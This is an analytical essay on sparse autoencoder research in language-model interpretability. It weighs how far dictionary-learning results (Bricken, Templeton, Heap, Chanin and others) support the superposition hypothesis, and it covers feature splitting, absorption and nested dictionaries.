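In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested the method on artificial activation vectors built from a known list of sparse features, and the autoencoder could recover the list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test and found nearly perfect recovery, provided there were enough latents and the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

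In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two small models from the open Pythia family. They studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) reads from and adds to. A language model explained and scored the latents much as GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2. On average the latents scored better than single dimensions, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is perfect.

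To test whether the latents affected the model's predictions, Cunningham and colleagues gave it a sentence in which Alice hands a snack to someone, where the correct prediction is Bob. They then copied in the activity of some latents from a version with Vanessa in Bob's place. This shifted the prediction towards Vanessa with fewer changes than editing along the directions of greatest variance required. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage came partly from sparsity.

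Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study in October 2023. They had first tried training models with one active neuron at a time, but this failed to produce clean neurons. They then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, of which 3,636, or about seven per neuron, were active often enough to study.

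One of the researchers rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation, which avoided the weakness of the SoLU study, where raters saw only strong activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it was for. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers thought anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The sample was small (162 latents and neurons in total) and the rater was one of the people proposing the method, but the gap is very large.

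One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar, and the closest one responds to a mixture of languages other than English. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. When they held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script.

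Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer from a different random start and learned a dictionary for it. They matched each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second whose activity was most similar over 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. Part of this gap may arise because each latent had about eight times as many possible partners as each neuron. Still, it would be strange for arbitrary directions to match this well. But the models had the same design and learned from the same text, so the match could come from the text.

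Replacing the neurons' outputs with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, at a particular penalty setting, preserved 94.5 percent.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and steering

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens,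 leaving roughly 12 million that did.

Many of these latents respond to things much more abstract than Arabic script. One latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and other errors in code.

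Templeton and colleagues tested their interpretations by steering, which means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This is fairly weak evidence, since any direction that makes the model talk about the bridge might do the same. The results with code are better evidence, because a change along one direction altered a specific step in the model's reasoning in the way the interpretation predicted. Holding the error latent high made the model report an error in correct code. When they made the same latent strongly negative, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Steering a latent for addition made the model say that a function which multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3, and explain that the function adds its inputs.

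Templeton and colleagues also built directions for a few concepts by subtracting the model's activations on unrelated examples from its activations on relevant ones. Most of these directions failed to change the model's behavior as expected, even for concepts where steering with a latent had worked, though each direction was built from only a handful of examples.

Researchers have since made dictionaries for many other models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one with about 65,000 latents from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers limited to one latent averaged 76 percent accuracy, and those limited to five averaged 80 percent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the same layer, which has 2,304 dimensions.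 Given a description of a latent, a language model could tell which passages activated it with about 90 percent accuracy. Editing the latents could make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. On average, edits scored 0.72 to 0.74 out of 1 for changing only the intended fact.

### From interpretable latents to superposition

Guha describes results like these as "direct empirical evidence for superposition". The argument, in its simplest form, is:

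1. Dictionaries contain more interpretable directions than the layer has dimensions.
2. Each of these directions is a separate feature of the network.
3. So the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is what superposition means.

Step 1 is true, but it is less of a discovery than it sounds. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, and Templeton and colleagues chose sizes in the millions. The sparsity penalty then makes the latents sparse whether or not the network's features are.

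Step 2 can fail even in a tiny network. Imagine a layer of two neurons in which one neuron detects curves and the other detects fur. There are two features and two dimensions, with no overlap and no superposition. A photograph may contain a curve (1, 0), fur (0, 1) or both (1, 1). Now train a sparse autoencoder with three latents on these activations:

| Latents in use | Penalty for a curve alone | Penalty for fur alone | Penalty for both |
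|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, fur | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Curve alone, fur alone, furry curve | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The "furry curve" latent points halfway between the two neurons. It can represent (1, 1) by itself with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, instead of using two latents with an activity of 1 each. If the neurons' outputs are A and B, a simple encoder can compute the three latents as ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A) and ReLU(1.41A + 1.41B − 1.41), which are enough to rebuild both outputs exactly for every photograph. Training therefore favors three latents over two. Someone who didn't know how the layer worked would find three sparse, interpretable, overlapping directions in two dimensions and conclude that the layer used superposition.

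The Golden Gate Bridge latent could be a combination of this kind, built from features for bridges, San Francisco and landmarks. A few thousand features can form billions of combinations, so even 12 million active latents don't rule this out.

Guha is also wrong to infer that the directions must be nearly orthogonal because there are more of them than dimensions. You can draw 72 directions in a plane, five degrees apart, and none will be nearly at right angles to all the others. Bricken and colleagues found that real dictionaries contain tight clusters of latents with related meanings.

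Two recent reviews accept the findings but do not conclude that they confirm superposition in real networks. *Case Study*, an undated assessment of the evidence, rates the hypothesis as validated in toy models but only "proposed" to "causally suggestive" in real ones. It notes that latents might outnumber neurons because the dictionary is too large or the network stores information redundantly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", and that dictionaries can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition. Even Templeton and colleagues, who were fairly convinced that the theory was useful, wrote in 2024 that it "still isn't that tested".

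### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary might also find interpretable latents because text itself is sparse. Most words and topics are absent from most passages, and this could be reflected in the activations of almost any network that processes text. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights.

They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

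- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which a token gets a new random vector each time it appears, so that the network can't recognize it.

Each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at a time. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each dictionary. Using only the description, it then classified whether the marked tokens in a passage were where the latent was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

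In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. But in the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

A random network might preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a dictionary can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks with a nonlinearity can make their inputs look sparser. They left open which effect explains the results for transformers.

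The dictionaries for random networks may not be wrong. Even a random transformer has far more tokens than dimensions, so its tokens are in superposition by the usual definition, and a latent that responds to one token corresponds to something real. But training did not produce this arrangement. The interesting version of the hypothesis is that training packs learned features into a layer, and a good interpretability score doesn't distinguish those features from words that were already in the text.

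Supporters of dictionaries can point to a similar check that Bricken and colleagues had already run by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-token latents and others they couldn't interpret, and concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone would produce. Heap and colleagues partly agree. Latents in the later layers of their trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models responded to only one or a few. They claim only that the average scores fail to show that dictionaries learn anything from training.

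*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B on other measures. Interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The trained model's latents were much better for classifying text and for removing misleading associations from a classifier, but worse on a test of whether deleting a concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected. Chanin has since found that the last two tests are unreliable because, with some settings, their scores fall as an autoencoder trains. The classification result is also hard to interpret, because classifiers do worse on a random model even when they use all of its activations.

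Board games may offer a cleaner comparison between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and others in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the way that words are. If so, dictionaries can't recover these concepts just from sparsity in the data, and their better results on trained models are stronger evidence that they have found something the network learned.

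### Dictionaries that can barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They started each latent in a random direction and kept it close to that direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. If good scores show that a dictionary has found the network's own directions, these dictionaries should score badly.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
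|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted dictionaries were nearly as good as the ordinary ones, even at editing. This weakens the argument from steering, because edits can work well with directions that are some distance from the best ones.

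The restriction is looser than it sounds, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So each latent could still learn a good deal about a feature. The encoder was also unrestricted. It determines when a latent fires, and the accuracy of a description depends on that. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions entirely, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learned directions matter, but the usual scores overstate how precisely an autoencoder has found them.

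The same researchers also tested the reverse case, using artificial data in which superposition was certain. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, but three other leading types recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, the best type recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. The task was hard because 100 dimensions is close to the compressed-sensing limit for this many features (20 × ln(3,200/20) is about 101, before multiplying by an unknown constant). A dictionary could therefore fail on a network that does use superposition, so supporters could reasonably have blamed the autoencoder if the dictionaries of 2023 had produced only nonsense.

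### What would be surprising without superposition

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false. Most of the dictionary results do rule something out, but usually something other than the absence of superposition:

| Finding | Surprising if | Unsurprising if |
|---|---|---|
| Latents make more sense than neurons | each neuron encodes one feature | features are merely rotated relative to the neurons |
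| Two models have matching latents | latents are accidents of training the autoencoder | latents reflect the text that both models learned from |
| Some latents track abstract things, such as errors in code | latents reflect only individual words | the layer has learned such features, however few |
| Steering has the predicted effect | the network ignores these directions | features are directions, however few |
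| There are millions of latents | — | researchers choose the number |

The dictionaries therefore support the direction claim much better than they support superposition. Researchers already had good evidence of meaningful directions that were not neurons, for example in word embeddings, but they had often chosen a concept first and then looked for its direction. With dictionaries, they found many such directions without choosing the concepts in advance. The latents for code errors and addition are good examples, and are hard to explain as side effects of sparse text.

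The best argument for superposition from dictionaries is probably the variety of what they contain. Some latents could easily be combinations of a few thousand basic features, but it is harder to believe that nearly all of them are. To settle the matter, someone would have to count the separate features. Shi and colleagues propose measuring superposition as the number of features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy. A number well above one would be very surprising without superposition, provided the features are not combinations of each other. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains.

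Interference would be further evidence of superposition, because features at right angles don't produce it. Bricken and colleagues may have seen some. The Arabic latents in their two transformers were active on nearly the same tokens (a correlation of 0.91), but their effects on the output were much less alike (0.23). Both made Arabic tokens more likely, but they also raised or lowered the probability of thousands of unrelated tokens, apparently at random and differently in each model. We would expect this if each model had packed the same features together in a different arrangement, but also if training had not corrected small effects on tokens that were already very unlikely.

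Steering could help distinguish these explanations. In toy models, strengthening one feature has side effects proportional to its overlap with the others. According to *Case Study*, nobody has measured this in a real language model by increasing one latent in steps and recording how the others change.

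## How the conjecture became the working assumption

Nobody has counted the separate features in a layer of a language model. But researchers were planning their work around superposition before they had any large dictionaries to examine, and the statements its proponents published from 2020 onwards show how this happened.

### What its proponents wrote

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues described superposition as a "circuit motif", a pattern that recurs across circuits. Their example was the car feature spread over dog neurons, and they wrote that networks do this "presumably to pack more features into the limited number of neurons".

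By June 2022, before the toy models were published, superposition had become the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons. When they introduced SoLU, Elhage and colleagues reported that researchers often treated superposition as "the default hypothesis" because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, but added that "there is little evidence" for it. They rated their own results as "moderate evidence".

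Elhage and colleagues published their toy models in September 2022. They concluded that the superposition hypothesis was "true in certain toy models". They suspected that superposition also occurs in real networks, but found it "very unclear what to generalize" from the toy models to those networks.

Olah's informal essay *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023) described resolving superposition as the foundation for the field's other aims, including finding larger structures in networks, comparable to organs in a body, and making claims about safety. He warned that everything in the essay was "extremely speculative", but he seems to have meant mainly the aims, since he wrote of "the extensive superposition of language models" as an obstacle researchers had already met. He also used superposition to explain a disappointing result. In networks with separate branches, similar neurons tend to gather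 in the same branch, but this breaks down in later layers, "likely due to superposition". He was using the hypothesis to defend another idea against contrary evidence. Lakatos would allow that if someone could check independently that the later layers have more superposition, but Olah offered no such check.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues still called superposition "a hypothesized phenomenon". One of those colleagues, Olah, said that it was now "primarily an engineering problem", according to AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety. He was talking about how hard superposition would be to undo, and assumed that it existed.

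By mid-2024 researchers were training sparse autoencoders, whose design assumes superposition, on models with billions of parameters. The hypothesis had also entered introductory teaching. An AISafety.info article says that training processes "consistently find ways to superpose features together", qualified only by the word "apparently". In a supporting footnote, it cites *Incidental polysemanticity* for an estimate of how many concepts real networks pack into their neurons. That paper had offered a rival explanation, arguing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has no need to pack concepts together.

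In November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed superposition among four core hypotheses of the field that have shaped its methods but are "not yet rigorously proven". They wrote that superposition is still not an established fact for large language models.

### "Solving superposition" as the goal

The hypothesis gave the field a goal. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers list every feature in a network. Their main reason was safety. They wanted to support claims about all of a model's behavior, including failures nobody had thought to look for, whereas testing covers only the inputs people try. With a complete list, a researcher might show that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. A researcher could not expect to show that the model has no such feature, because a model that represents the world has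 to represent deception too. In 2023 Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, but it was the "north star" of his group's research.

If a layer's features line up with its neurons, listing the neurons lists the features. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a researcher could find one interpretable direction, remove it from the activations and search what remains. Under superposition this procedure fails. For example, when five features form a pentagon in a plane, removing the direction of feature 1 leaves a single line. Features 2 and 3 point one way along that line and features 4 and 5 point the other, so the search can no longer find a separate direction for each.

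Conversely, someone with the complete list of features could use compressed sensing to "unfold" the layer's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and undoing superposition as the same task.

A layer with rotated features but no superposition also needs a method for finding its features, and by their definition that method would "solve superposition." Listing features is a sensible goal whether or not the hypothesis is true. But once researchers called this goal solving superposition, any progress on listing features sounded like progress on superposition.

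### Removing it, decoding it, or both

Elhage and colleagues saw three strategies, and the first was to train models without superposition. In the toy models, it was easy to do this by adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, where ‖h‖₁ is the total size of the narrow layer's activations, but the models then dropped the less important features. The researchers expected dropping features to do a lot of harm in language models, which store facts about people as little known as some of the paper's contributors. Such people presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens, and superposition stores features that rare with the least interference.

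The second strategy was to leave the model alone and find its feature directions after training. This doesn't harm the model's performance, but researchers have to decide how many features to look for, and the search is enormous. For a large model, they imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary of features perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer. They also have to decode however much superposition the finished model contains, without the interference that pushes a model towards less superposition during training.

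The third strategy was to reduce superposition a little and then decode the rest. Elhage and colleagues had a neat argument that a small reduction should cost almost nothing. Let L(s) be the loss of a model with an amount s of superposition, and suppose training has found the best amount, s\*. The slope of L is zero there, so for a small reduction δ

L(s\* − δ) ≈ L(s\*) + ½L″(s\*)δ²

Halving the reduction therefore cuts its cost to a quarter.

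The SoLU researchers first tried to avoid superposition because they thought this would be easier than undoing it. Bricken and colleagues abandoned this approach when they found that neurons stayed polysemantic even without superposition. The finding made them more cautious about what superposition explains, but the method they turned to relies more heavily on the superposition hypothesis.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues based their use of sparse autoencoders on the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues drew two design choices from the same hypothesis: few latents should be active at once, and there should be more latents than neurons. They also based the first choice on an old idea that many of the underlying variables in the natural world are sparse. For the second, they wrote that "we believe that the MLP layer likely uses superposition" (the MLP layer is the one that contains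 the neurons).

Each of the three strategies takes superposition as given, and researchers could pursue any of them for years without a test for it.

### How researchers judged success

The loss shows whether a language model is improving during training. Bricken and colleagues looked for a comparable number for dictionaries but found none satisfactory, so they relied on several criteria. People should be able to describe when each latent is active and how changing it affects later layers, and the two descriptions should agree. Together, the latents should explain a significant part of what the layer does.

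Bricken and colleagues introduced these criteria on the supposition that some dictionary exists in which each activation vector is close to a sparse sum of directions. If one does, the criteria are reasonable tests of whether a dictionary is useful. But a dictionary for a layer with rotated features could meet all of them, because none requires the layer to hold more features than neurons. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's announcement of the October 2023 paper, described the result as evidence for "better units of analysis than individual neurons", a fair description that would be just as true without superposition.

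### Assuming it and believing it

Scientists can assume a hypothesis in order to work without thinking that anyone has confirmed it. Astronomers who searched for Vulcan had to assume that it might be near the Sun, and the search was worth making even though they found nothing. Superposition's proponents usually hedged when they discussed the hypothesis itself. The hedges tend to disappear when it is the background to something else, often within the same text:

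| Text | Discussing the hypothesis | Using it |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, June 2022 | "there is little evidence" | SoLU is "designed to reduce polysemanticity and superposition" |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | "a hypothesized phenomenon" | the autoencoder has an "ability to recover features from superposition" |
| Barez and colleagues, November 2026 | "remains a hypothesis" | autoencoders "exploit this structure to recover millions of distinct features" |

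In these texts, researchers thought superposition likely and worked as if it were true, but none announced that it had been confirmed in language models. Bricken and colleagues even declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Newcomers are probably at greater risk, since they could easily read the right-hand column as settled knowledge.

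### Tan: not yet a paradigm

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Daniel Tan asked whether the field had any good paradigms. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who used it for the shared framework that tells researchers in a mature field what to study and how. Olah and colleagues had already written in 2020 that interpretability seemed to lack one. Tan scored several candidates out of five, in what he described as a quick and unpolished post:

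| Candidate | Evidence | Generality | Basis for further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2021 mathematical account of how transformers combine many simpler functions | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Features are directions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Superposition scored highest for the work it made possible and lowest for evidence. Tan argued that polysemantic neurons, the largest body of evidence, have other possible causes, and that toy models may differ from language models in important ways. Dictionaries could also succeed because they sort activations into clusters. Suppose a network represents animals by leg length and tail length, but sees only a few species. A dictionary might learn one latent per species and miss both properties the network uses, much like the dictionary with a latent for furry curves. Tan suggested testing whether k-means, a standard method for sorting points into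 k groups, would do about as well as an autoencoder.

The scores are a little inconsistent. Superposition, as usually stated, includes the claim that features are directions, so it can hardly be more general than that claim. Tan was really scoring the generality of the assumption that the world contains many sparse features, which is easier to accept.

Tan was still "quite confident that superposition is essentially correct", which was why he was studying circuits with sparse autoencoders. He also acknowledged that incomplete paradigms are useful. Kuhn would have gone further, since he thought a new paradigm is largely a promise of success that later work has to fulfil. Kuhn's view is a good defense of adopting superposition in 2022, but the defense gets weaker the longer the promise goes unfulfilled.

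### Greenblatt: what anyone would have expected

A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a 2024 post about the Alignment Research Center's search for mathematical ways to explain neural networks, listed "strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition" among the field's achievements. The commenter left open whether networks use the features in that form. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the evidence for superposition showed anything surprising.

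Greenblatt replied that the evidence supports two simpler claims: neurons don't each do a single thing, and the residual stream represents more things than it has dimensions. People had predicted both without looking inside a model, because there was never much reason to expect one job per neuron, and a transformer limited to one thing per dimension could hardly work. In Greenblatt's view, interpretability researchers had themselves raised the idea that neurons have single meanings, and it now looked less plausible than the default guess that networks are hard to take apart.

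By Lakatos's standard for new facts, this is a serious objection. But "things" is a looser word than "features". Four neurons for shapes and four for colors can represent sixteen colored shapes, with one feature per neuron and no superposition. The success of transformers shows that their layers can distinguish more things than they have dimensions, but it doesn't show that the layers hold more separate features than dimensions.

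The commenter largely agreed with Greenblatt and said the evidence was really for features being sparse. The commenter was far from certain that a truly basic description of a network would include superposition at all. But the commenter still found it surprising that sparse dictionaries give more interpretable directions than principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Even someone who believed in superposition might have expected the older method to do well on the most important features. Greenblatt answered that each latent covers only a tiny fraction of what a model does, and that human-written explanations of either kind of direction account for roughly none of the model's performance. But Greenblatt accepted that the advantage of sparse dictionaries had not been entirely predictable.

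The remaining evidence is for sparsity. Superposition requires sparsity, but a layer with fewer features than neurons can also have sparse features. A more specific prediction would answer Greenblatt better. The most precise one so far is about loss and width, but the test of it treated tokens as the features, which made superposition almost certain.

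## Failures of the dictionaries and the repairs offered

Much of the evidence for superposition now comes from sparse autoencoders. If they recover a network's own features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add ones it missed. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations should agree, and a latent for a concept should be active whenever the concept is present. From 2023 onwards, researchers found exceptions to all three predictions. The fault could lie with the autoencoder, the superposition hypothesis or the claim that features are directions, and researchers mostly blamed the autoencoder.

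### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues found what they called feature splitting when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on their one-layer transformer. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64 text, which is computer data written as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents, one responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The difference between letters and digits also affects the model's predictions. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit rarely follows a digit token, and the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does.

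Splitting can therefore uncover real distinctions, but it also makes any list of a network's features depend on the size of the dictionary. In response, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return. In their account, the network places similar features close together because they have similar effects on its output. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent, and a larger one separates its members. If so, the size of the dictionary matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one.

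The conjecture also explained why small dictionaries contain latents that respond to every instance of a single token, such as a P at the start of a word. These latents are strange because the model has simpler ways to handle single tokens. If such a latent stands for a whole cluster, larger dictionaries should have separate latents for P in different contexts, and the researchers found them when they looked by hand.

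But latents also merged as dictionaries grew, which shouldn't happen if a larger dictionary only adds detail to a summary, so the pattern was more complicated than a tree. The conjecture also changes the superposition hypothesis. In the toy models, features that often occur together had orthogonal directions where possible, whereas under the conjecture related features have directions close together. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the toy models had missed something important.

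### "Starts with S"

Splitting does little harm if the resulting latents are easy to recognize. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identifies a worse problem, in which a latent seems to represent a concept but does not activate in some cases where the concept is present.

"A is for Absorption" studies how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, represents the first letter of a word. It compares latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind, with linear probes trained for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction best separates one class from another, here words that start with a given letter from words that don't.

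In one dictionary, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in any capitalization, activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it supplies a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the probe's, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

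They called this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two orthogonal directions of length 1, and "short" activates both:

| Token | Intended latents | Penalty | Latents with absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

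With absorption, the "short" latent points halfway between the direction for "short" and the direction for starting with S. Training favors this latent for the same reason it favors the one for furry curves, but absorption doesn't need an extra latent, because "short" always starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with artificial data, using four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. Then they made a specific feature, like "short", occur only together with a general one, like "starts with S". The general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent had absorbed the general feature's direction. Superposition can't be the cause, because the features' directions did not overlap.

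They found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, which counts against the idea that larger dictionaries come closer to the true features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Absorption also matters for safety, since a latent for deception would be a poor detector if it failed to activate in some arbitrary set of cases.

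### Nested dictionaries

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, a different training objective should reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can alone, and so does each larger group that contains it. A small group has too few latents to give every word its own, so it needs a general "starts with S" latent that also activates on "short". On artificial data with a hierarchy of features, the nested autoencoder recovered the features, while an ordinary one showed absorption.

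The repair also worked on a real model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had much less absorption and splitting than other designs in the *SAEBench* tests, and that their performance stayed stable or improved as they grew. The change helped, as the diagnosis implied it would.

Nested dictionaries are an incomplete repair. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that correlated features cause errors in dictionaries with too few latents, and the inner groups of a nested dictionary have few latents by design. Two tests from February 2026, both on artificial data, gave different results. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the features have correlations and a hierarchy, nested dictionaries had the best latents, though another design reconstructed the data better. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the nested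 design was one of the three that recovered very few of the features. Those features had no hierarchy, so a design meant to capture one had no advantage.

Testing new designs for absorption was still standard in mid-2026. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, used the first-letter task in May. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the task to families of concepts in June.

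### Is Einstein a feature?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on one complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2 model and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

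Some of these latents were variations on ones the smaller dictionary already had, while others were new and improved its reconstructions. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary did considerably worse on text containing that phrase. So a small dictionary leaves out some of what a large one captures, whereas the "true features" conjecture suggests that it would only summarize the large one more coarsely.

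They then trained a second, "meta" autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents instead of on the network's activations. It represented each direction as a sum of about four latents from a new dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

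Leask and colleagues concluded that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler features. They blamed the sparsity penalty, which favors a latent for "blue square" just as it favored the one for furry curves. The evidence fits that account but doesn't establish it for any particular latent. If features with similar effects have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues supposed, a direction for Einstein would lie close to those for science and Germany even if Einstein were a single feature. The parts also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein.

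*MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes, as a repair, training both autoencoders at once and penalizing the first whenever the second can easily rebuild its directions. The penalty pushes the latents apart, but if the network represents Einstein with a direction close to the one for science, it would push the Einstein latent away from its true direction. A successful run would therefore show that latents can be made harder to decompose, but not that they are closer to the network's features.

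Leask and colleagues were unsure whether a network has a single correct list of features, and advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Same data, different dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues matched latents across two transformers and treated the agreement as a sign that the features were real. They wrote that one would expect such agreement if models were "literally representing some finite, discrete set of features in superposition". If so, two dictionaries for the *same* transformer should agree even better.

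Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. They paired up the latents to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of latents were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per dictionary, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones also had good explanations, so a latent with a clear meaning may not appear in another run.

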